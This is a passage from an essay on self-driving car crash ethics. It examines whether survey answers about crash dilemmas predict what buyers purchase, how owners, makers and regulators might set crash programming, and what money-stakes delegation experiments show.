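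This work may help show how a model would decide if it controlled a car. It can't show what human buyers want, because the human answers it uses as a standard aren't about buying cars. A model that matched those answers perfectly would only reproduce the judgements of onlookers. Asking it the 2015 purchase questions as well wouldn't show what buyers want either, because the model never has to ride in the car.

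## Whether survey answers predict what people buy

Survey answers about crash dilemmas could mislead a carmaker in two ways. The surveys mostly describe a choice between certain deaths, whereas a real buyer only accepts a slightly higher or lower risk. People who say what they would buy also don't have to pay for it. Researchers know a fair amount about how answers change when the deaths become uncertain, but much less about real purchases. The closest example comes from ordinary cars that people drive themselves.

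### The objection that real cars face risks

*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) argued that crash dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and that nobody should base engineering or policy on them. Anthony was the chief technology officer of Perceptive Automata, which developed software for self-driving cars. An earlier Axios piece, *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (Anthony and De Freitas, 2019), argued that publicity about the dilemmas could be making people distrust the technology. If so, some of the reluctance in the 2015 ratings may have come from the story of a fatal crash that respondents had just read.

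The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car in a crash dilemma would have enough control to choose between outcomes. A slow car can usually stop, and a car going too fast to stop probably can't steer well enough to control whom it hits. Keeling (2019) discusses this argument in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, along with Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids's argument that reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about certain outcomes. Some experimenters accept part of the criticism. Frank and colleagues, for example, concede that their dilemmas exaggerate the decisions cars will face.

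The critics recommend other ways to make cars behave well. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* concludes that a car should respond to all such cases with its best emergency stop. This is close to the lane-keeping policy described earlier, and if every manufacturer adopted it, buyers would have no self-protective car to choose. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, want to test how cars handle new driving situations. They think we probably shouldn't presume that a car has the common sense to cope with these, as we do for a person who passes a driving test.

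Keeling replies that a decision under risk depends on how likely each outcome is and on how good or bad it would be. In the standard theory, a car should take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of

*cr*(*ω*) × *u*(*x*)

over every way *ω* that the world might be. In one of these, for instance, a pedestrian steps into the road. Here *cr*(*ω*) is the car's degree of confidence that the world is like that, *x* is what would then happen if the car took the action, and *u*(*x*) is the moral value of that outcome. Trolley cases remove the uncertainty so that people can concentrate on *u*, which a car also needs when it faces risks. Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which helps physicists understand real gases although no gas is ideal.

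This is a good defence of crash dilemmas in ethics, where the aim is to find out what matters. It is less helpful for predicting purchases, because buyers may not weigh outcomes by their probability. If a man says he would reject a car that is certain to kill him, his answer doesn't show whether he would ignore a one in 10 million chance of the same death or dread it far more than the odds warrant.

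Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan give a different reply in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. They argue that small shifts of risk add up over millions of trips. A bull bar, the metal frame that some owners fit to the front of a car, can move harm from the car to the people it hits, even though it makes no decisions.

Software can do the same. Suppose a car passes closer to cyclists to stay further from oncoming traffic. Each pass lowers the passenger's risk of death by 1 in a billion and raises the cyclist's by 3 in a billion. If 10 million cars each overtake 1,000 cyclists a year, ten fewer passengers and thirty more cyclists will die each year. A regulator should care about that. But each owner's yearly risk of death falls by only 1 in a million, and they may not care enough to pay for that. The reply therefore explains why the programming matters to society, but doesn't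 show that buyers care about it.

### When injury is possible but not certain

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced certain death with a stated chance of serious injury, including death. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk and asked them to program their own car. The car would enter a tunnel, find five pedestrians in its way, and hit either the wall or the pedestrians. Participants believed that three other owners were making the same decision, but a computer script supplied the others' choices.

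| Experiment | People | Risk to the driver | Risk to the pedestrians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% | same as the driver's | fewer chose the wall as the shared risk rose |
| 2 | 276 | 10, 50 or 90% | 10, 50 or 90%, in every combination | fewer chose the wall as the driver's risk rose, and more as the pedestrians' risk rose |
| 3 | 111 | 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% | participants could name the level at which they would switch to the wall | the average level rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it |
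| 4 | 200 | 90% | 10, 50 or 90% | more chose the wall when others did |

Most participants made the utilitarian choice, even though they would be riding in the car they were programming. They did so less often when that choice put them in more danger.

Experiment 1 gives the clearest evidence of self-protection. At every level of risk, staying on course put five people in the same danger that swerving would put one person in. Anyone who only wanted to minimise injuries would have chosen to swerve every time. Fewer people chose to swerve when the risks were high, so some must have cared about something else, most likely their own safety.

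Experiment 2 is harder to interpret, because a utilitarian would also consider the risk to the driver. If the driver has a 90% chance of injury and each of the five pedestrians has a 10% chance, swerving causes 0.9 injuries on average and staying on course causes 0.5. A utilitarian would then stay on course, which de Melo and colleagues count as the non-utilitarian choice. Of the other eight combinations, swerving causes fewer injuries in seven and the same number in one. So part of the shift away from swerving into the wall could come from people trying to reduce the total harm.

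In Experiment 3, a driver who counted each injury equally would switch to the wall once the risk to each pedestrian exceeded a fifth of their own, which is 10% when the driver's risk is 50%. On average, participants switched at a pedestrian risk lower than their own. But de Melo and colleagues counted people who would always choose the wall as switching at 0, and people who would never choose it as switching at 100. The average therefore combines people who weighed the risks with people who followed a fixed rule, and may not represent any individual participant.

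When death is no longer certain, self-protection thus grows or shrinks depending on who is in more danger. It shrinks when the driver's risk is low and the pedestrians' is high. Many real conflicts will be like this, since cars protect their passengers better than pedestrians, so people may be less selfish in realistic cases than the 2015 stories suggest. But even the lowest risk in these experiments, 10%, is far greater than the risk a car imposes on an ordinary trip.

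Experiment 4 also bears on Gogoll and Müller's prediction that exploited owners will give up the self-sacrificing setting. Some participants read that 55 to 85% of people in earlier studies had chosen the wall, depending on the pedestrians' risk, and others read that only 5 to 35% had. Those who read the lower figures were less likely to choose the wall, which supports the psychological part of the prediction. But many still chose it, so cooperation didn't collapse. The experiment had only three rounds and nobody got hurt, so it can't show what would happen over years on the road.

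### Braking, sharing risk and overtaking a cyclist

Many people prefer a self-driving car to brake and stay in its lane, even when this doesn't produce the best expected outcome, according to a 2019 study by Björn Meder and others described in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023). The study doesn't measure self-protection, because staying and swerving both endangered other road users. But it suggests that some people who choose "stay" in a crash dilemma want a car that keeps to its lane. Because of this finding, Tolmeijer and colleagues designed their own scenarios so that an emergency stop was impossible.

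In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl studied everyday traffic instead of crash dilemmas. They showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of traffic and asked how a self-driving car should manoeuvre. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users, and Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be weaker when the choice is about risk. This fits the results of de Melo and colleagues for low risks to the driver. However, participants only moved a car in a picture, so they did not give up any safety themselves.

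In everyday driving, the owner often risks a delay rather than death. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles about a commuter with an important meeting. Her car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids overtaking. Only one expert, a legal specialist, said the car *should* stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should overtake. Their reasons included the cyclist's comfort, since a car close behind can be stressful.

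When the experts predicted what *would* happen, they often mentioned the commuter's wish to arrive on time, and several expected her to take the wheel and overtake. When they said what *should* happen, they talked more about benefits to everyone, such as smoother traffic and lower emissions. This resembles the approval-purchase gap, but the experts were guessing how other people would behave. Conflicts of interest can also be much milder than a crash dilemma. Here, overtaking might suit both the commuter and the cyclist.

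### Behaviour in a virtual car

People may act differently when they have to steer. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had volunteers in Germany drive a virtual car. The researchers analysed the choices of 189 people, two-thirds of them men, with an average age of 24. Each wore a headset and drove through fog at 36 km/h along a two-lane road. When figures appeared ahead, the driver had about four seconds to choose a lane.

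In one set of trials, a single person stood in one lane and two, four or six people stood in the other. Almost every driver hit the single person. When the other lane held two people, only 7 of the 189 drivers hit the pair.

In the self-sacrifice trials, two to seven people stood in the left lane and the right lane led over a cliff. About half the drivers went over the cliff every time, even when only two people were in the left lane. The others were more likely to do so when the group was larger. Faulhaber and colleagues compared several simple models of the drivers' choices, and in the best one, the change in behaviour came between four and five people.

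Comparing the two sets of trials roughly shows how much extra weight people gave their own lives. About 96% of drivers would kill one stranger to save two, but only about half would consistently kill themselves to save two or more. Self-protection was common, but much weaker than the self-protective car's "at all costs" rule. A driver who would die for five people but not for two follows neither of the programs that the 2015 surveys described.

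Part of the difference may come from the experiment's set-up. Some participants said afterwards that they thought the car was too slow to kill anybody, so they had driven into the group to stop the car before it reached the cliff. They thought they were choosing injuries over a death, which isn't particularly selfish. Others, especially younger people, may have treated the experiment as a game. Fifteen people dropped out because of nausea or because they objected to the situations, which may have removed some of those who took the experiment most seriously.

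A written survey from the same period gave very different results. Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, asked Czechs to choose between the death of a car's passenger and that of a pedestrian. Among the 176 people who imagined sitting in the car, only 27% chose their own death. Another 187 people imagined voting on a rule for all cars, and 20% chose the passenger's death. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Both groups leaned towards protecting the passenger, with no sign that people wanted one rule for their own car and another for everyone else's.

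The Czech and German results aren't directly comparable, because the drivers in Germany could always save at least two people by dying. Still, either would give a carmaker a poor forecast of sales. Faulhaber and colleagues observed what people did in the last seconds before a crash, whereas a buyer chooses a program in advance and mostly thinks about other things.

### Answers that cost nothing

Economists call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay *hypothetical bias*. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (2020), Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt reviewed experiments on ordinary consumer goods and found that people overstated what they would pay by about 21% on average. If people overstated by the same percentage for self-protective and utilitarian cars, they would still prefer the same car. Someone who said she would pay an extra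 $1,210 for a self-protective car and $605 for a utilitarian one would really pay $1,000 and $500.

The bias matters more if it is larger for one car than for the other, and it could be larger for either. People don't have to act on their survey answers, so they may overstate their interest in the utilitarian car, even if they aren't deliberately hiding selfish views. The real preference for self-protection would then be stronger than their answers suggest. But the surveys also require people to picture the crash, which may lead them to overstate their interest in the self-protective car.

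Surprisingly, people can be more utilitarian in real decisions than in hypothetical ones. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn and colleagues gave people a real decision about whether five mice would get an electric shock or only one. (The shock was fake, but participants didn't know that.) People who considered the same decision as a hypothetical were twice as likely to leave the five mice to be shocked. People's answers to standard written dilemmas also didn't predict what they did with the mice. But unlike car buyers, the participants didn't have to risk their own safety or spend any money.

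By a rough calculation, self-protective programming might be worth only about $10 to a buyer over the life of the car. With the illustrative figures used earlier, it lowers the owner's risk of death by 1 in 10 million a year, or 1 in a million over ten years. American government agencies value safety measures at somewhat more than $10 million for each death prevented, and a millionth of $10 million is $10.

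The true risk is unknown, but it would have to be much higher to affect many purchases. For the program to be worth $1,000, crash dilemmas would have to threaten an owner's life about once in 100,000 years of ownership. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* reports about 33,000 deaths a year on American roads, or roughly 1 in 10,000 people. Crash dilemmas alone would therefore have to be a tenth as dangerous to owners as all road accidents now are to the average American, which is hard to believe of cars that are supposed to be safer than human drivers.

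Buyers don't usually calculate like this. Someone who has read that a car might kill its passengers may refuse it at any discount, and a rival company could advertise that risk. The 2015 ratings may predict reasonably well how people would react to such advertisements, but they are a poor guide to what people would buy if the crash program were one line in a long list of specifications.

### Heavy cars as a revealed preference

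People already buy cars that protect them while endangering others. When two vehicles collide, the heavier one changes speed less, which generally makes it safer for its occupants and more dangerous for everyone else. In *Pounds That Kill* (2014), Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated that, for a struck car of a given weight, an extra 1,000 pounds in the vehicle that hits it raises the risk of a death in the car by 40 to 50%. If 20 in 10,000 such crashes would otherwise kill someone in the struck car, the extra weight raises that to about 29.

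In 2024, *The Economist* analysed about 7.5 million crashes in 14 American states and found the same pattern. For every 10,000 crashes, the heaviest vehicles killed 37 people in the other car, compared with 5.7 for vehicles of median weight.

Buying a vehicle shows a revealed preference for the whole vehicle. Suppose a couple with three children and a caravan buy a large SUV (sport utility vehicle). They may want the seats, the towing power, the high driving position or the look, and might have bought a lighter vehicle with the same features if one had been on sale. Their purchase shows that they preferred this SUV to the alternatives at the going price, but not that they would have paid anything for its weight.

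Even buyers who choose a heavy car for safety may not want to shift harm to others. They may not know that a heavy car does this, since safety ratings mainly measure how well a car protects its own occupants. They may also overestimate the benefit to themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported in 2025 that extra weight gives occupants hardly any more protection once a vehicle is heavier than average.

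However, the claim that people will choose machines that serve them at others' expense requires only that they know about the harm and buy anyway, not that they want it. Researchers could test this by telling some buyers how much danger each car model poses to other people and comparing their purchases with those of buyers who weren't told. If the information made no difference, that would be fairly strong evidence that concern for strangers has little influence on car purchases.

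Sales of heavy cars could still fail to predict sales of self-driving cars programmed to put their passengers first. Weight matters in every serious collision, so a buyer who cares only about safety has far more reason to pay for it than for a program that might never run. Buyers may also expect less blame for owning an SUV than for explicitly choosing to have their car protect its passengers at all costs.

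It is unclear whether any study has observed real purchases of cars that differ in their crash programming. Such a study would need at least two similar cars on sale whose makers had published different rules, and buyers may never get that choice. Some makers may not have a rule to publish. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* explains that developers train some newer systems to imitate human driving, and such systems need not contain any explicit instruction about whom to protect.

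## Whether buyers, makers, operators or the law decide how a car behaves

Car buyers can easily find a heavy vehicle, but they can choose a self-protective car only if someone sells one. Bonnefon and colleagues named three groups that might decide how cars handle crash dilemmas: buyers, the companies that program the cars, and governments, which can restrict what those companies offer. Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, add a fourth group, the fleet operators. If buyers don't make the choice, their preferences affect how cars behave only through what the other three groups think buyers want.

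### An ethical knob for the owner

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagined a dial that lets the passenger choose how the car behaves. On the altruistic setting, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. On the impartial setting, it counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. On the egoistic setting, it always saves its passengers. If only pedestrians are at risk, the car minimises deaths on every setting, so the egoistic car behaves like the hybrid that most of Sui's participants said they would buy.

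A second version of the dial has a continuous range of settings and handles risks as well as certain deaths. The passenger's life gets a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and an outsider's life gets 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each person's weight by their chance of dying and takes the action with the lower result. The table uses Contissa and colleagues' numbers for one passenger and one pedestrian.

| Passenger's weight | Chance that swerving kills the passenger | Chance that staying kills the pedestrian | Weighted risk of swerving | Weighted risk of staying | The car |
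|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 | swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | stays |
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | stays |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.0198 | 0.01 | stays |

In the last row, the pedestrian is certain to die, although swerving would spare everybody 98 times out of 100. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this. Even under their proposal, owners could choose only within a limit that each legal system sets on how selfish a setting can be, and the maker would be liable for a knob that goes past it.

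Contissa and colleagues favour letting the owner decide, partly because of how criminal law treats necessity. The law may excuse a driver who kills several pedestrians to save his own life. A programmer who writes the same decision into a car is in no danger herself, and they think no legal system would accept her choice. They argue that if the passenger sets the knob that controls whom the car protects, the decision is again made by someone whose own life is at stake.

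This step looks weak. They say themselves that necessity requires a present danger, and a man who turns the knob in his driveway isn't in any. They also argue that an owner who chose in advance can't claim that he merely let the car carry on. It is hard to see why choosing in advance would rule out that excuse but not necessity.

Their point about insurance is more promising. The owner would still have to compensate victims, so insurers would presumably charge more for the egoistic setting. In the earlier illustration, a self-protective car's extra safety is worth about $1 a year to its owner, and the car has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of killing ten pedestrians. An insurer that paid $10 million per death would need to charge that owner about $10 more a year. Any payout above $1 million per death would make the egoistic setting cost the owner more than it is worth. If insurers could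 see the setting, owners could keep the knob and the social dilemma would largely disappear.

Some owners may not want responsibility for how their car behaves. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 people about vehicles that had injured a pedestrian. Participants held the owner of a driverless car more responsible than a passenger in an ordinary taxi, although neither controlled the vehicle. They also blamed robotaxi passengers more than ordinary taxi passengers. This seems to be because people expect users of driverless cars to foresee what could happen. They would probably blame an owner even more for choosing the egoistic setting.

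### The case for one setting

Gogoll and Müller think the owner shouldn't choose how the car behaves. They argue that owners who understood the social dilemma would agree to give up that choice as long as everybody else had to as well. This is a contractarian argument, which justifies a rule by showing that people would accept it in their own considered interest. Bracanović quotes their rule: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

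They don't expect carmakers to adopt the rule voluntarily, because the companies are spread around the world and an industry standard is especially hard to agree on when it goes against what customers want. So they want governments to impose a standard on manufacturers directly.

Gogoll and Müller also noticed that programming cars to minimise deaths would give people a reason to share them. Such a car would sacrifice a lone passenger to save two pedestrians, but it wouldn't sacrifice three passengers to save the same two. In theory, someone could pay strangers to ride along for protection, though they think this very unlikely.

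The argument works only for people who gain from the agreement, which leaves out buyers who rarely walk near traffic. For them, the rule would need a moral justification. On average, the 2015 respondents also opposed a legal requirement. Gogoll and Müller could answer that those respondents saw only the passenger's side, and the later experiments that described both sides offer some support for this.

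Bracanović rejects both the knob and the mandatory rule. He argues that a mandatory rule replaces a person's own moral judgement with the state's at the moment when it matters most. He also compares the rule to the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them so that each person's organs can save two or more patients. The lottery would save lives but leave everyone afraid. The comparison isn't close, because the lottery kills people who were in no danger and posed none, while a passenger is riding in the machine that threatens the pedestrians.

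Bracanović wants cars to have no rule for choosing between lives. But such a car must still do something when ten people step into the road. If it brakes and stays in its lane, it may kill them all, even though its designers didn't rank anyone's life above another's.

### What Mercedes-Benz said

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told the magazine *Car and Driver* that if a car can be sure of saving only one person, it should save the one inside. He based this more on what a car can control than on loyalty to customers. A car can protect its occupants fairly reliably, but nobody knows what it will hit once it swerves to avoid somebody.

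Newspapers reported that Mercedes would put its drivers ahead of pedestrians. Its parent company, Daimler, then denied having decided to favour occupants. It said that neither programmers nor machines may weigh human lives against each other, and that German law wouldn't allow it.

The episode shows that makers face pressure from two sides, though it reveals little about how any Mercedes would behave, since the company wasn't yet selling a car that could drive itself. Contissa and colleagues predict that competition for buyers would lead makers to favour passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues add that makers must avoid public outrage, which in this case came first. A maker may conclude that saying nothing is safest. It could still quietly favour passengers, but buyers who don't know how a car is programmed can't reward the company for it.

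### Robotaxis and settings on sale

A robotaxi passenger pays for a trip in whichever car arrives. She can use another company or drive herself, but she doesn't program the car. The operator has its own reasons to care about people outside the car. If it had to pay the same compensation for every death, killing ten pedestrians would cost it ten times as much as killing one passenger, so a company that only wanted to minimise payouts would run utilitarian cars. But a passenger's death might frighten away more customers than a pedestrian's.

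Operators also need permission to use the streets. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Injuring even one person outside the car can evidently do an operator serious damage.

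No carmaker or robotaxi service appears to offer a choice of crash programming. The closest option on sale is a choice of driving style. Since late 2025, Tesla owners with the company's driver-supervised software have been able to select a profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often. An owner who selects it saves time and probably puts other people at somewhat greater risk. Figures on how many owners use the profile would therefore be useful evidence of how owners actually weigh their own interests against other people's. They would be weak evidence about crash dilemmas, because the owner shares the extra risk and remains responsible for the driving.

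### What the rules require

Germany has written the most detailed rules. An Ethics Commission appointed by the transport minister reported in 2017, parliament passed an act on autonomous driving in 2021, and a decree added technical requirements in 2022. At the time of the act, European approval rules assumed that every vehicle had a driver, according to the government's bill. The European Union adopted rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, two years after an expert group advised the European Commission on the ethics. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024.

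| Rule | Status | Passengers and people outside | Numbers of lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 | advice | those who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who aren't involved; nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves | programming that generally reduces injuries may be justifiable, but not offsetting one victim against another |
| European expert group, 2020 | advice | cars may need to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to protect them equally | no fixed rule; crash behaviour should follow from a fair distribution of risk |
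| German act, 2021 | law | human life comes first; no weighting by personal features | no rule |
| German decree, 2022 | law | protection of people outside must not rank below protection of occupants | no rule |
| EU approval rules, 2022 | law | the same principle as the German decree | no rule |
| UK act, 2024 | law | no ranking | sets a standard for overall safety |

The clause in the decree, which German lawyers call the "Mercedes rule" after von Hugo's remark, rules out the self-protective car. In the earlier example of a lorry stopped in the lane, a car may not mount the pavement on the ground that its passenger matters more than the person standing there. But none of these rules clearly requires a utilitarian car, and a car that always brakes and keeps to its lane would probably comply with all of them.

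The Ethics Commission couldn't agree on the underlying principle. It accepted that minimising the number of victims might be justified if this lowered everyone's risk equally before anybody knew who the victims would be, which is close to Gogoll and Müller's reasoning. But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. If a car already threatens several people and can only reduce how many it hits, the Commission thought it might be permissible to do so. These positions give engineers little clear guidance for a car that must choose between one passenger and ten pedestrians.

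German law also makes it hard for a private person to run a fully driverless car, because it sets conditions that a transport company can meet but few families could. Under the decree as amended in May 2026, reproduced on the website Verkehrslexikon, the keeper (the person or company that runs the vehicle) must have someone test-drive it and check its brakes, steering, tyres and sensors every day before use. The vehicle also needs a full inspection every 90 days and a supervisor with an engineering or similar technical qualification. The authorities approve each vehicle for a defined operating area, and the keeper may not activate further automated driving functions without permission.

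Private buyers can own a less automated car. According to the research service of the Bundestag, German law allows "Level 3" cars, which drive themselves in certain situations, but the driver must take over when they reach their limits. For fully driverless vehicles, the industry is mostly asking for rules that suit fleets. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, calls for making it easier to extend operating areas, letting companies as well as individuals act as supervisors, and introducing permits that apply across the EU.

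The British act makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how a car drives itself. It also requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and roads safer overall. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. It is unclear whether the government has settled the final text of the principles.

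A standard for overall safety could still allow cars to shift risk onto people outside them. Suppose careful human drivers would kill 100 occupants and 50 pedestrians over some distance, and self-driving cars would kill 40 occupants and 55 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths would fall from 150 to 95, but walking would become more dangerous. The principles would have to protect each group separately to prevent this.

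The United States leaves more decisions about how a car behaves to companies. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists no US federal law on self-driving cars and no binding US ethical requirements as of 2024.

### Whether a utilitarian rule could cost lives

We can work out when a law requiring utilitarian cars would cost more lives than it saved, as Bonnefon and colleagues warned it might. Let *S* be the lives saved by safer driving for each unit of adoption, and *D* the extra lives saved if the cars are also utilitarian. Let *Au* be adoption without the rule and *Ar* adoption with it. The cars save *S* × *Au* lives without the rule and (*S* + *D*) × *Ar* with it, so the rule saves lives on balance only if

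*D*/*S* > *Au*/*Ar* − 1.

In Study 6, the median rating of how likely people were to buy a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. These ratings aren't adoption shares, but if they were, regulation would save more lives overall only if the required crash programming saved more than 1.8 times as many lives as everything else about self-driving cars.

That can't happen if the cars are as safe as their supporters hope. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a forecast that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents. If the cars also prevented 90 of every 100 deaths, only ten would remain, so *D* could be at most 11% of *S* even if the rule prevented all ten. A fall in adoption of more than 10% would then always increase deaths overall.

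The real value of *D* is probably much smaller. If it is 1% of *S*, a fall in adoption from 50% to 49.5% cancels the gain. In the earlier illustration, utilitarian programming saved about 90 lives a year in a country with 100 million self-driving cars. If the cars also prevented half of 33,000 annual road deaths, *D* would be about 0.5% of *S*.

So the warning is correct that a small loss of buyers would be enough, but the rule wouldn't necessarily put buyers off. In the illustration, each buyer would lose safety worth only about $1 a year, and the rule would at least stop rival companies from advertising self-protective cars to people who fear being sacrificed. In Japan, people who read that the law required the sacrifice were about as interested in buying as people who read that it didn't. A milder law like Germany's, which prohibits favouring passengers without ordering the car to sacrifice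 them, might put off even fewer buyers.

Robotaxi use has grown quickly. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported more than 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and 400,000 in February 2026. Chen and colleagues put the 2024 fleets at about 1,500 Waymo cars and over 3,000 robotaxis in China. Their fleet counts are only a rough guide, since their paper contains errors, including the claim that people were reluctant to ride in self-protective cars, which reverses the 2015 finding.

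The growth in ridership shows that many people will ride in a driverless car without being able to choose how it behaves in a crash. It doesn't show how they would react if told that the car might sacrifice them. Even if some stopped riding, the number of rides might not fall while cars are scarce. A service that can provide 20,000 rides a day and gets 25,000 requests would still be full after losing a tenth of its customers.

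Going by Waymo's figures, its rides doubled about every seven months. At that pace, losing 1% of rides would set the service back by about three days, and a drop as large as the one from 59 to 21 would set it back by about ten months. Growth will slow at some point, and people who stayed reluctant would be a permanent loss. But if their reluctance faded as they got used to the cars, the rule would only delay growth, and it would keep saving lives every year.

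## How people instruct machines that act for them in games with real money

Researchers can't let people choose a car's crash program and then wait for a real crash, but they can let people set up a simple machine to play a game for money and keep what it earns. If people tend to give machines selfish orders, they should do so when the orders have consequences, even if the sums are small. In the results so far, people who act through a machine sometimes treat others better than people who act for themselves, and sometimes worse.

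### Leaving the air conditioning off

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, set self-interest against the common good in a self-driving car. Participants decided whether to run the air conditioning, which made their own trip more comfortable but harmed the environment for everybody.

An invented example shows why this is a social dilemma. Suppose four drivers each gain 3 points of comfort from their own air conditioning, but every unit in use takes 1 point from each of the four. Switching it on leaves a driver 2 points better off, whatever the others do. But if all four switch it on, each ends up with −1 point, instead of 0 if none do.

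According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, the first experiment had 96 American participants. Half decided whether to turn off the air conditioning as they drove, and the other half programmed the car in advance. The programmers were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off, however selfish or selfless they considered themselves. Follow-up experiments with more people found the same effect, bringing the total to 1,225 participants. The effect also appeared in an abstract version of the game without cars.

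In Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019), Gratch says the result surprised the researchers, who had expected machines to make people more selfish because earlier research had found this with human intermediaries. Their explanation is that programming makes short-term rewards less prominent. A driver who is already hot turns on the air conditioning, while someone who programs the car beforehand can think more about the environment. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports that people who programmed a vehicle in advance cooperated more than people who interacted directly.

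People may be more considerate when they program a machine because they decide in advance, rather than because a machine acts for them. In an earlier study of fairness, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch got the same result when they asked people to write down beforehand what they would do in every possible situation, without telling them that they were programming anything. Economists call this the strategy method.

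Car buyers also decide before any crash happens, as did the people who answered the 2015 surveys. The air-conditioning result therefore doesn't contradict the surveys. People might program a car more considerately than they would drive it and still want it to protect them at a pedestrian's expense. Participants in the experiments were also giving up only a little comfort, which is easier than giving up their lives.

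When the machine takes over only part of the driving, the effect may depend on which part. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023) reports experiments in which 300 people, in 150 pairs, steered robotic vehicles over the internet. The two drivers collided if neither gave way, and over repeated meetings they earned most by taking turns. Automatic braking made drivers give way more often, but turn-taking could collapse when they left the coordination to the machine.

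### Giving to a common pot

In a collective-risk game, a group must put enough money into a common pot to avoid a likely loss. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports such a game, played in groups of six, mostly by university students in Brussels. Each player started with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into the pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached 120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it.

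Some groups played for themselves. In others, each student picked one of five ready-made agents to play for them:

- one that always gave 0
- one that always gave 2
- one that always gave 4
- a "compensator", which gave only if the other five had put in 10 or less between them in the previous round
- a "reciprocal" agent, which gave only if the others had put in 10 or more.

The students saw letters instead of these names, so the labels couldn't make one agent sound kinder than another. Another group of students built their own agent by choosing its opening move, a threshold, and what it should give when the others' contributions were above, at or below that threshold.

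Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues later ran a larger version online, with 460 people in groups of four (*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, 2025). Each person started with 40 coins worth 10 pence apiece. All the delegators had to program their own agent by filling in a table that set how much it gave in response to the others' average contribution in the previous round. They could also set a pot size at which the agent would switch to a second table.

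| | Brussels students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 6 | 4 |
| Target for the pot | 120 | 80 |
| Chance of losing everything below the target | 90% | 50% |
| Groups that reached the target by playing themselves | 8 of 12 | 37 of 44 |
| Groups that reached the target through agents | 20 of 23 | 42 of 71 |

The online figures are for the first of two games. The Brussels figure for agents combines the results for ready-made agents (13 of 15 groups) and agents that students built (7 of 8 groups).

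Delegation appears to have helped in Brussels, but with so few groups, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. There was no such benefit in the larger experiment, where some participants could give 0, 2 or 4 coins per round and others any whole number from 0 to 4. With three amounts to choose from, groups with agents put significantly more into the pot than groups that played for themselves, but reached the target no more often. With five, they gave about the same but reached the target much less often (around half the time, compared with 91%).

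The announcement by VUB, a Brussels university involved in the research, says that people who delegate contribute more to the collective good. The total in the pot was larger with delegation only when people had three amounts to choose from. In both conditions, though, delegators' agents were less likely to give nothing, which supports a weaker version of the claim.

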